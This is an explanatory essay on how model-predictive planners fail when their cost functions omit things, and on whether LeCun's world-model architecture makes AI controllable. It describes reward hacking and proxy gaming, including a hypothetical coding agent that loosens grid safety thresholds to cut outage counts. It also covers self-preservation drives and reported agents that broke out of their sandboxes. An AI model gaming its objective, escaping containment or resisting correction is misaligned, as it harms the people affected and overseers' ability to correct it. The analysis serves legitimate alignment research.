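# Specification failures in model-predictive planners and what they imply for AI built on world models

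## How a planner turns a cost function into actions

Model-predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. A computer uses a model of the machine and its surroundings to predict where different courses of action would lead. It scores each prediction and starts on the course with the lowest score. A moment later, it plans again from the machine's new state. Engineers use MPC in process plants, energy systems, robots and self-driving cars.

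The cost function is the formula that produces the number. In classical MPC, people write it, choosing its terms and their weights. The model was traditionally a set of physical equations, but in much recent work it is a world model, a neural network trained to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Some researchers, most prominently Yann LeCun, propose building advanced AI this way and expect written objectives to keep it controllable. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a planner does when its cost function leaves something out.

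### The loop

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a room with people in it. It first uses its sensors to estimate the current state, including its own position and speed and the positions of the people. The planner proposes sequences of actions for the next few seconds, and the model predicts the states that each sequence would produce. The cost function scores each predicted trajectory, and the planner picks the sequence with the lowest cost. The robot executes only the first action of that sequence, then observes again and replans, perhaps using the remaining actions as a first guess.

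The planner discards most of each plan because prediction errors accumulate with every step, and a fresh observation clears them. Replanning takes computing time, which *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce by keeping the old plan until the robot's actual state drifted too far from the predicted one. On a real robot arm, this method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, against 34 of 50 with replanning at every step, and it queried the model over 80% less. Replanning speed varies widely between systems. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017), a small racing car built at Georgia Tech replanned 40 times a second as it drove around a dirt track. Meta's *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) took several seconds per plan with a world model of 8 billion parameters.

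### The problem in symbols

In each cycle the planner solves an optimisation problem. Slightly simplified from the version that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give in their survey of the two fields, it is:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_0 = s, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k), \qquad h(x_k,u_k) \ge 0$$

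Here $s$ is the state the robot has just observed, $u_k$ is the action planned for step $k$, and $x_k$ is the predicted state at that step. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The model $f$ predicts the next state from a state and an action. The stage cost $\ell$ is added at each step up to the horizon, and the terminal cost $V$ stands for everything that happens after it. The function $h$ expresses the constraints, such as a speed limit or a forbidden area.

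A good terminal cost lets the planner work well with a short horizon. Many engineers still set it to zero, which leaves everything after step $N$ out of the planner's objective.

A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, while a soft constraint adds a penalty that other terms can outweigh. A guardrail, meaning a term or constraint that people add for safety and not to get the task done, can be hard or soft. Sometimes no plan satisfies all the hard constraints, and then the solver returns nothing, so engineers often penalise violations instead of forbidding them, as Reiter and colleagues explain. With the right kind of penalty and a high enough weight, the planner still satisfies the constraint whenever some plan can, and otherwise returns the plan with the smallest violation.

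Suppose the designers of the delivery robot define the cost as seconds taken + 10 × expected contacts with people. An expected contact count of 0.1 means one bump in ten crossings, on average. The planner has found three paths.

| Path | Seconds | Expected contacts | Cost at weight 10 | Cost at weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the edge | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Through a gap | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 7 |
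| Straight across | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 18 |

At weight 10 the robot goes through the gap, which saves two seconds but carries a one-in-ten chance of hitting somebody. At weight 30 it goes around the edge, though the room, the robot and the model are the same. The designers' concern for the people in the room enters the calculation only through that weight, which sets whether a contact counts as much as ten extra seconds or thirty. A hard constraint of zero expected contacts would allow only the path around the edge, but if the room were so crowded that every path carried some risk, the planner would have no allowed path.

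Cost functions written for real systems are longer but of the same kind. The one for the Georgia Tech car had three weighted parts. The first penalized distance from the middle of the track and added 10,000 for leaving the track. The second was the squared difference between actual and desired speed. The third penalized sideways slip and added another 10,000 once the slip angle passed 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees). Williams and colleagues also made the penalty for leaving the track shrink by a tenth with each step into the future. Without that discount, the controller worked in simulation with perfect dynamics but failed on the real car, because a hard knock could send most of the candidate trajectories off the track, and the search became unstable when nearly all of them were rejected. They also found it difficult to class a barrier as a hard or a soft constraint, because the car should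 never hit one but still has to steer its way out if it is going to hit one anyway.

### How planners search

A steering angle can take infinitely many values at every step, so a planner can't compare every possible path. It has to search, either by following gradients or by sampling.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the gradient method for a world model that works on latent states, the lists of numbers in which a learned encoder summarises images. The planner starts with a random action sequence, uses the model to predict the final state, and measures the squared distance from that state to the latent state of a goal image. Because a neural network is differentiable, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would alter the distance. It adjusts all the actions slightly to reduce the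 distance, then repeats the process. The method makes few calls to the model, but it settles in the nearest local minimum, where no small change improves the plan. One remedy is to start from several action sequences. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021), the planner for a simulated car started from going straight, steering left and steering right, ran 100 gradient steps from each, and kept the result with the lowest cost.

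Sampling needs no gradients. The simplest form draws random action sequences, scores them all and takes the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) improves on this by sampling in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of sequences from a bell curve, keeps the few lowest-cost ones (the "elites"), then moves and narrows the curve to fit them. In *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), each plan takes 30 rounds of 300 candidates with 30 elites, for a total of 9,000 candidates. CEM was the planner in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) and remains the planner in Meta's robot models, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and its successor RoboJEPA.

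Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also draws random sequences, but it averages them instead of selecting a few. Each sequence gets a weight proportional to $e^{-S/\lambda}$, where $S$ is its cost and $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. With costs of 6, 5 and 8 and a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.26, 0.705 and 0.035, so the lowest-cost sequence dominates. At a temperature of 10, they are 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28, which is close to a plain average. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) explains that MPPI draws its samples around a single nominal plan, so it averages variations on that plan rather than separate routes across a room, which would make little sense to blend.

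The choice of search method can change what a machine does even when the cost function stays the same, so the cost function alone may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran CEM and their version of MPPI on the same car with the same cost function. At a target speed of 11 metres per second, driving counter-clockwise with a neural-network model, MPPI completed every lap and CEM completed about 66%, though CEM's successful laps were faster. They attributed the difference to CEM having to accept the best 20% of its samples, whereas MPPI can give almost no weight to any trajectory that leaves the track.

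Sampling works even when the cost function is jagged and needs only a model that can run forwards, but it scales badly as the horizon and the number of controls grow. Derivative-based methods scale much better but require smooth functions.

### Planning at run time, and training beforehand

Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computing before the machine is deployed. An algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward (a cost with the sign reversed). It uses these rewards to gradually adjust a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action. After training, the policy selects actions almost instantly, without searching. The mathematics overlaps heavily with that of MPC, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) presents the two as complementary views of sequential decision-making.

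When people change their minds about what a robot should do, a planner is easier to adjust than a trained policy. If the robot's designers raise the contact weight from 10 to 30, a planner uses the new weight in its next cycle. A trained policy still reflects the old weight, and Reiter and colleagues note that changing the cost may require a whole new set of training data. A planner can also guarantee that it respects its constraints, which is difficult for RL policies. However, that guarantee holds only within the planner's model, so the robot may still violate a constraint in the actual room if the model is wrong.

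People can write the objective themselves or have a program fit it to data, and with either kind of objective, the machine can plan at run time or follow a trained policy. All four combinations exist. The Georgia Tech car is a planner with a written objective. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) pairs a written objective with a trained policy. Its reward encodes tracking accuracy, control effort and robustness to disturbances, and the trained controller needs negligible computation to run.

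Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) studied a planner with a learned objective in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*. They fitted the cost function of an MPC controller to choices between pairs of trajectories and tested it on three simulated masses joined by springs. In one test a formula stood in for the human judge, so they could compare the controller with one that used the formula itself. The controller with the learned cost did about 36% worse on average after 20 comparisons and about 1% worse after 1,000. The remaining combination, a learned objective and a trained policy, is familiar from language models trained on their users' preferences. The same learned reward can serve a planner or a policy. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses one in a planner and notes that it could also train a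 policy, though this would take extra training time.

The argument that planners are safe because people can read their objectives therefore applies only to written objectives. Some planners have objectives that are partly written and partly learned. A planner may have a written stage cost and a learned terminal cost. RoboJEPA minimises a formula that people wrote, the distance between predicted and desired image features, but the features come from training.

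### What can go wrong

A specification failure is harmful or useless behaviour caused by the objective, constraints or horizon that people chose, rather than by a broken part. It can take several forms. In cost exploitation, the planner finds a plan that scores well on the written cost but defeats its purpose. The delivery robot might push a trolley ahead of itself, so that the trolley hits people while the robot's own contact count stays at zero. In a guardrail conflict, a safety term conflicts with the rest of the cost or with the situation, and either is overridden or causes harm itself. For example, a robot forbidden to risk any contact might stand still in a fire exit. An unintended subgoal is an intermediate aim that nobody wrote but that the planner adopts because it lowers the cost, such as clearing the room by sounding a horn before crossing.

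Model exploitation can happen even when the cost function has no flaws. The planner finds a plan that scores well only because the world model predicts its outcome wrongly, such as a short cut through a glass door that the model treats as open air. Agrawal and colleagues measure this as the plan's final distance from the goal in the simulator minus the distance the model predicted. A large positive difference means the plan ended much farther from the goal than predicted. Models also err at random, so a wrong prediction counts as exploitation only when the search chooses a plan because of the error.

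Suboptimality, unlike cost exploitation, means that the planner misses a plan that would have been better by its own cost function. Jain and colleagues trace it to short horizons, local optima, approximate models and the planner's failure to allow for its own later replanning. In one of their simulations, a car that looks five steps ahead stays behind a slow vehicle because changing lanes has an immediate cost and the gain in speed comes after the horizon. When they searched for a substitute cost function that made the same planner change lanes, the true cost fell by 86%. A better planner would also have fixed this problem, but it would not fix cost exploitation and may well find the loophole sooner.

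Faults in sensors or code are another kind of failure, because a planner that starts from a wrong estimate of the current state can plan perfectly and still crash. On the Georgia Tech track, lost GPS signals caused far more failures than the controller did, and Williams and colleagues counted laps with lost signals as invalid rather than as controller failures.

Specification failure is hardest to distinguish from suboptimality, because people choose the planning horizon as well as the cost function. If a car with a five-step horizon gets stuck behind a slow vehicle, it loses some time. If the same horizon kept the planner from seeing a collision on the sixth step, it would be odd to call the result merely suboptimal.

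## The view that written objectives make AI controllable

Yann LeCun believes that people can control an advanced AI system by writing down what it should minimise. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, served as Meta's chief AI scientist, and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design". He said that large language models (LLMs) depend on fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main run, for control and safety. AMI Labs aims to build agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails", and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among their uses.

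### LeCun's architecture

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper he still cites in lectures. A perception module estimates the current state, and an actor searches for action sequences. A world model predicts the states each sequence would lead to, and a cost module scores those states. LeCun calls this model-predictive control (MPC), except that the world model and the cost function are learned.

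That difference seems to undercut the case for written objectives, but training produces only part of the cost:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which people write and which then stays fixed. The terms $TC_j$ make up the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ and prepares the whole system for each task.

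LeCun suggests giving a robot intrinsic costs for excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. He also suggests social terms that make people's praise rewarding to the robot and their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints". LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that immutability is not enough.

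In MPC terms, the critic is a learned terminal cost. It predicts later intrinsic cost so that the planner does not have to run the world model far ahead. A short-term memory stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. During training, the critic retrieves an old state and learns to predict the intrinsic cost that followed. A delivery robot's critic, for example, might learn that a crowded doorway usually leads to a high intrinsic cost a minute later.

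| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and world model | Estimate the current state and predict later ones | Training |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores each state for discomfort or danger | People write its terms |
| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Training on past states and costs |
| Weights | Set the importance of each term | The configurator, task by task |
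| Actor | Finds a low-cost action sequence | A search procedure, plus policies trained on its results |
| Configurator | Sets subgoals and adjusts the other modules | Training, by a method that LeCun leaves open |

The configurator is the weak point in this arrangement. Making a guardrail term immutable does little good if the configurator can reduce its weight to almost nothing. The delivery robot took a different path when only the contact weight changed. LeCun would let the configurator reshape the critic freely but allow it only simple changes to the intrinsic cost, because complex changes could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He also calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

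Planning is slow, so the actor can also train a policy to reproduce the planner's choices and then act without searching. LeCun compares the two modes to Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and deliberate "System 2". In the fast mode, the policy chooses actions without using the world model or the cost, so a robot has guardrails only to the extent that its policy has learned to imitate them.

### Guardrails in the 2026 lecture

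LeCun gave guardrails a more prominent place in *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University on 1 April. The system he described searches for actions that accomplish the task, "subject to safety guardrails". The task cost applies to the final predicted state, and guardrail costs apply at every predicted step. A delivery robot's plan would therefore score badly if the robot would hit a person on the way to the right place. The predicted states are latent states produced by a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), LeCun's name for the type of network that includes V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA.

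For long plans, the planner uses a hierarchy of levels, each with its own guardrails. In the lecture's example, somebody in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The upper level minimises the distance to Paris and gives the lower level the subgoal of reaching the airport. The lower level minimises the distance to the airport, which means going down to the street and taking a taxi.

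LeCun describes guardrails in two ways that don't quite match. He uses "subject to," the standard phrase for introducing a hard constraint, but his diagrams show guardrail costs, which would make the guardrails soft. The two designs would behave alike most of the time but differ when safety and the task conflict.

He also advised other AI scientists to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of MPC, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. In his 2022 paper, he explains why with an example from driving. A car might need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning to discover that taking a turn too fast ends badly, whereas a driver with a grasp of physics can predict that the car will skid.

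### The case for control

People can read a written objective. LeCun lists four ways to specify behaviour: program it directly, write an objective, train the system to copy an expert, or infer an objective from what the expert does. He prefers writing an objective to programming the behaviour because it takes less engineering and handles unexpected conditions better. A reviewer can check whether the delivery robot's cost function penalises contact with people, and how heavily. Nobody can check an LLM that way by reading its parameters. Still, reading a term is easier than foreseeing the plans it will lead to, and the reviewer could not read the critic at all. Some intrinsic terms would also depend on learned perception, since a reward for "joy in nearby humans" needs a network that recognises joy.

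A written objective is also easier to change than a trained policy, and the same world model can serve many tasks. However, LeCun's full architecture has less of this advantage than a bare planner. If the designers rewrote an intrinsic cost term, the critic would keep predicting the old cost until they retrained it, and any policy trained on old plans would keep acting on that cost until it was retrained too. The guardrails are supposed to be immutable, so the flexibility mostly applies to the task objective.

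The argument most relevant to safety is that a planner checks each candidate plan against the guardrails before acting, so it can reject a harmful plan even in a situation its training didn't cover. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes an LLM's general tendencies but doesn't check its individual actions. The planner's check works only if the world model predicts the harm and the guardrail recognises it in the predicted state. The fast, reactive mode skips this check.

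Finally, LeCun expects safety to come from ordinary engineering. He usually compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made dependable through decades of testing and redesign, without first solving engine safety in general. He took a similar line in an October interview with Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), which covered recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He called the incidents "totally preventable".

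Those agents were not planners of the kind he proposes, so the incidents provide little evidence for or against his design. His diagnosis is a bigger problem for his position, because a system that causes harm by doing exactly what people asked is a case of specification failure, and a planner follows its cost function just as literally. The remedy he points to, a better sandbox, is also separate from the objective. The jet-engine approach works only where engineers can see the failures and survive them.

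### The industrial record

MPC has a long history of use, which LeCun's proposal lacks. Shell first applied its version in 1973. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) used vendors' figures to count more than 4,600 applications up to 1999, over twice as many as Qin and Badgwell had counted in their survey five years earlier. Oil refining accounted for 67% of the applications they could classify, and *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (Badgwell and Qin) also reports that the technology is most widely accepted in refining and chemical plants. One controller at an olefins plant handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

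A process unit tends to be most profitable where several operating limits meet, so much of the money in MPC comes from running closer to those limits without crossing them. Early users of one controller on a refinery column put the gain at $150,000 a year. Most industrial controllers use models fitted to test data from the plant, so LeCun's learned world model is less of a break with practice than it might seem.

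Industry has been cautious about hard guardrails, though. Every product Qin and Badgwell surveyed allowed hard limits on the settings the controller adjusts, but soft limits were the norm for outputs such as temperature. A hard limit on an output can make some processes unstable, and a large disturbance can leave the solver with no plan that meets the limit. Three products offered hard output limits as an option, and two of those ranked them so the controller could drop the least important first. One widely used product, DMC-plus, switched itself off if its plan would end too far from the target. Simpler controllers ran underneath the MPC layer in any case.

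The survey counts installations rather than accidents, so it doesn't measure how often written objectives fail. It does show that companies found controllers with written objectives useful enough to keep buying them for plants where engineers know which variables matter and can measure them. Even for these plants, Qin and Badgwell expected future products to use several objective functions, because it is "so difficult to express all of the relevant control objectives" in one.

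### What the proofs guarantee

Control theorists can prove two properties of a suitably designed MPC controller. Recursive feasibility means that if the planner has an allowed plan now, it will still have one at every later step. Stability means, roughly, that the machine settles at its target.

Neither property is automatic. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second and can slow by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. A hard constraint forbids it from touching the wall, but its planner looks only one second ahead. When the wall is 1.6 metres away, the planner can still find a plan that satisfies the constraint, because a braking robot travels only 1.5 metres in the next second, but the robot no longer has room to stop and will hit the wall.

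The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a group of states where a simple backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely without breaking a constraint. For the robot, this could mean standing still in a clear spot. Lee explains that this works because, after the robot executes the first action, the rest of the old plan remains available and the planner can add one step of backup control at the end. The resulting plan satisfies every constraint, so the planner always has at least one allowed plan.

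The same shifted plan gives stability if, under the backup controller, the terminal cost falls at each step by at least the stage cost. The shifted plan no longer includes the stage cost that the robot has just paid, and the fall in terminal cost covers the step added at the end. If $J_t$ is the lowest total cost the planner can find at time $t$, then

$$J_{t+1} \le J_t - \ell(x_t,u_t)$$

If the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, and some technical conditions hold, the total cost keeps falling until the robot gets there.

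The robot also has to start from a state that has an allowed plan. If its planner looks one second ahead and must end every plan at a standstill, a robot already moving at 2 metres per second has no such plan. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that a larger terminal set admits more starting states. When the terminal set is a single point, a longer horizon also admits more. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the terminal conditions with a weighted extra stretch of plan. Its guarantee covers certified regions of starting states, which grow as the weight increases.

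Lee's proof also assumes that the predicted next state is the actual next state. Engineers can relax this assumption if they know how wrong the model might be. For example, *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025) uses a terminal set that must work for every model in a specified range, with a margin for bounded errors. Lee notes that disturbances, estimation errors, changing constraints and incomplete searches all need additional analysis, and a robot in a room with people faces all of them.

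Using MPC doesn't by itself give LeCun's architecture these guarantees. Someone would first have to establish an error bound for the neural world model, and training a critic to predict future costs doesn't ensure that its output falls in the way the proof requires. Even a complete proof would cover only what the designers wrote. A proof that the delivery robot reaches its target with zero contacts would be just as valid if the robot pushed a trolley into people.

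### What the view predicts

People who hold this view need not expect engineers to write a perfect cost function at the first attempt, but they must expect them to find most loopholes in simulation or early trials, trace each one to a particular term, and fix it without opening another. If better planners keep finding loopholes faster than people can close them, being able to read the objective is much less useful than LeCun supposes.

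Guardrails should hold when they conflict with the task, even in situations the designers did not foresee, because the planner applies them to every predicted step. A guardrail that holds only after someone retunes its weight for the new situation would be weak support for this view, because the control would come from the tuning.

LeCun's planner is meant to produce subgoals that nobody wrote, such as taking a taxi, so the claim must be that guardrails at each level will block the harmful ones. Because LeCun places basic drives in the intrinsic cost, a drive such as self-preservation should appear only if people write it in, a point he debated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019. This would be hard to test in a robot with the costs he suggests for bodily damage and low energy, since those terms already give it a written reason to protect itself.

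Replanning should correct small model errors, and each failed prediction should help improve the world model. Model exploitation should therefore become rarer with experience, though it might not if the planner's search finds new errors as quickly as training removes old ones. Learning from failure also helps little when the first failure does irreversible damage.

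## The view that written objectives leave the alignment problem unsolved

The computer scientist Stuart Russell expects written objectives to cause harm through what they leave out. He wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

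Suppose the delivery robot is carrying soup. Its cost function includes only travel time and the number of contacts with people, so the planner will corner harder to save a tenth of a second, even if this spills the soup.

### The argument from omitted variables

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell calls giving a machine a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI, and he includes control theory, where the objective is to minimise a cost function. He accepts that the model works for games such as Go, but he sees very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly in the real world. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. LeCun's plan to have people write the basic drives would not reassure him, because the harmful objectives he has in mind are ones that people wrote.

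Russell's usual example is social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably. He gives no measurements there, and these algorithms are not model-predictive planners, so the example illustrates his argument but does not test it on planners.

The word "often" matters, because a planner may only need to bring a variable to an ordinary value. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an Alignment Forum post, considers an AI that should make exactly 15 widgets and loses the square of any error. If $v$ is the number of widgets, its expected score is

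$$\mathbb{E}[-(v-15)^2] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v]-15)^2$$

Ordinary production can bring the average to 15, but the AI can still gain by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity or taking over its suppliers. Many MPC costs, including the speed term for the Georgia Tech car, have this squared form. But a planner whose model predicts a single future for each plan has no variance to reduce, and a car that can only steer and accelerate has few ways to control its surroundings.

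### A theorem on incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. People give a robot a proxy for what they want, an objective that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world until it can't raise the proxy any further.

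Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

For example, suppose a planner divides a budget of 10 units between two goods, $a$ and $b$. Their true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, but the planner's score is $\sqrt{a}$ alone.

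| Units of a | Units of b | Planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

True value peaks at 4.47 with an even split of 5 and 5, but the planner moves everything to $a$, which lowers true value to 3.16. If it started with 1 unit in $a$ and 9 in the other, anyone watching its early moves would see the score and the true value rise together. The last unit it moves adds only 0.16 to the score and reduces true value by 0.84.

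The loss in this example is limited because $b$ can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For every level of utility $u$, the achievable states worth at least $u$ must form a compact set, which roughly means that states too far in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy that rises with each attribute it covers, optimisation lowers utility to any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the true value were $-e^{-a}-e^{-b}$ and $b$ could fall to −5, the planner would choose $a=15$ and $b=-5$, and the true value would drop from about −0.01 to −148. If $b$ could fall to −10, the true value would drop to about −22,000.

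These theorems describe a robot that can always gain from more of something. A delivery robot has nothing left to gain once it reaches its destination, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, although the soup is still at risk on the way. The theorems also assume that nobody changes the proxy.

Without that last assumption, the results are more favourable to LeCun's picture of engineering by trial and revision. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from spending a little more of the shared resource on it. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. When $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 9, an extra unit of $a$ is worth about three times as much as one of $b$, so raising a score based on $a$ also raises true utility until the split reaches 5 and 5. People then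 have to change the score or stop the robot. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, it doesn't interfere with their corrections, and they know how much the attributes they left out matter.

An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a long time in a common state. If the proxy objective also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent scores best by staying at that step forever. LeCun's proposed penalty for low energy reserves carries a similar risk. A charged battery is a means to other things, but with enough weight on that penalty, a delivery robot might never leave its charger.

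### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could make things worse. They compare policies, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

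In other words, the proxy is hackable if it ever ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can't randomize which rooms it cleans, but fails if it can. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Cleaning the attic, plus the bedroom half the time, scores 1.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is worth less.

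Their main theorem generalises this. If a robot can choose from all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state, so small changes in probability can trade one source of reward for another. The problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but the proof constructs them from the true reward, which the designers don't have.

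Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy is hackable even if the only behaviour it misranks is one that no search would find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for simplified objectives but doesn't estimate how often they fail.

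### Why the theorems cover written costs too

These theorems depend on which outcomes or policies the proxy ranks wrongly, not on where the proxy came from. They apply to a cost that an engineer wrote as well as to one that a program fitted to human choices, although the written cost is easier to read and correct.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this view explicit. They study fixed objectives based on outcomes rather than actions, whether people wrote them in code or a program learned them. Their main example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and has to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

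They calculate how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to be safe. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, d_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and spread of true value when an agent maximises an arbitrary objective. The last term measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

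The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent, because they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In practice, a single penalty for hitting people covers countless outcomes. An extended version of the theorem lets all the outcomes in a group share a value. The bound could then be small if a broad group such as "nobody gets hurt" is easy to reach, though Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic groups would be about as hard to reach as single outcomes.

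They also prove that limited optimisation of a poor proxy can do better than acting without information. Their limited optimiser weights policies by an exponential of their score, much as MPPI weights trajectories. A planner's temperature setting might therefore also serve as a safety control, though the proof shows only that a useful setting exists, not how to find it.

### Byrnes's critique of LeCun's architecture

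Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to design the built-in drives of a brain-like AI, raised similar worries about LeCun's intrinsic cost in 2023. That cost would have to detect things like joy in nearby humans, but LeCun's paper gives no code for this, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for joy, pain, praise, human company and interaction with people. The designers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost.

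The written term now contains a learned detector, and a planner would optimise against it. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they praise it in their delirium. The detector might score video frames of this scene very high for joy, praise and company, and zero for pain. It would be working as trained, but its designers would have chosen the wrong thing to measure. In another example, the AI edits films of happy people and finds that certain textures make the detector's score rise sharply. Here the detector itself is wrong, and freezing it, as LeCun's rule of immutability requires, would preserve the error.

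The critic can err in a similar way. An AI that invents new technology will consider plans unlike anything in the critic's training. If the critic badly underestimates the cost of a few strange plans, the search will favour those plans.

Byrnes also does not think that simple drives would make an AI care about people. Hunger, pain and curiosity all give an AI reasons to gain control of its situation, and the social terms in its objective would have to outweigh those reasons. Treating the AI well would not be enough because, he points out, sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and kind treatment does not make them kind. Kindness has to be a separate motivation, and nobody knows how to write it as an objective.

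This leads him to ask what intrinsic cost code, training environment and other design choices would give people strong reason to expect a controllable or caring AI that can still do human-level research. He considers this an open problem, but not a hopeless one. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps low thousands of lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what those lines are. He also thinks researchers should solve the problem before they build the rest of the architecture, since they might otherwise learn how to build powerful AI without knowing how to make it safe.

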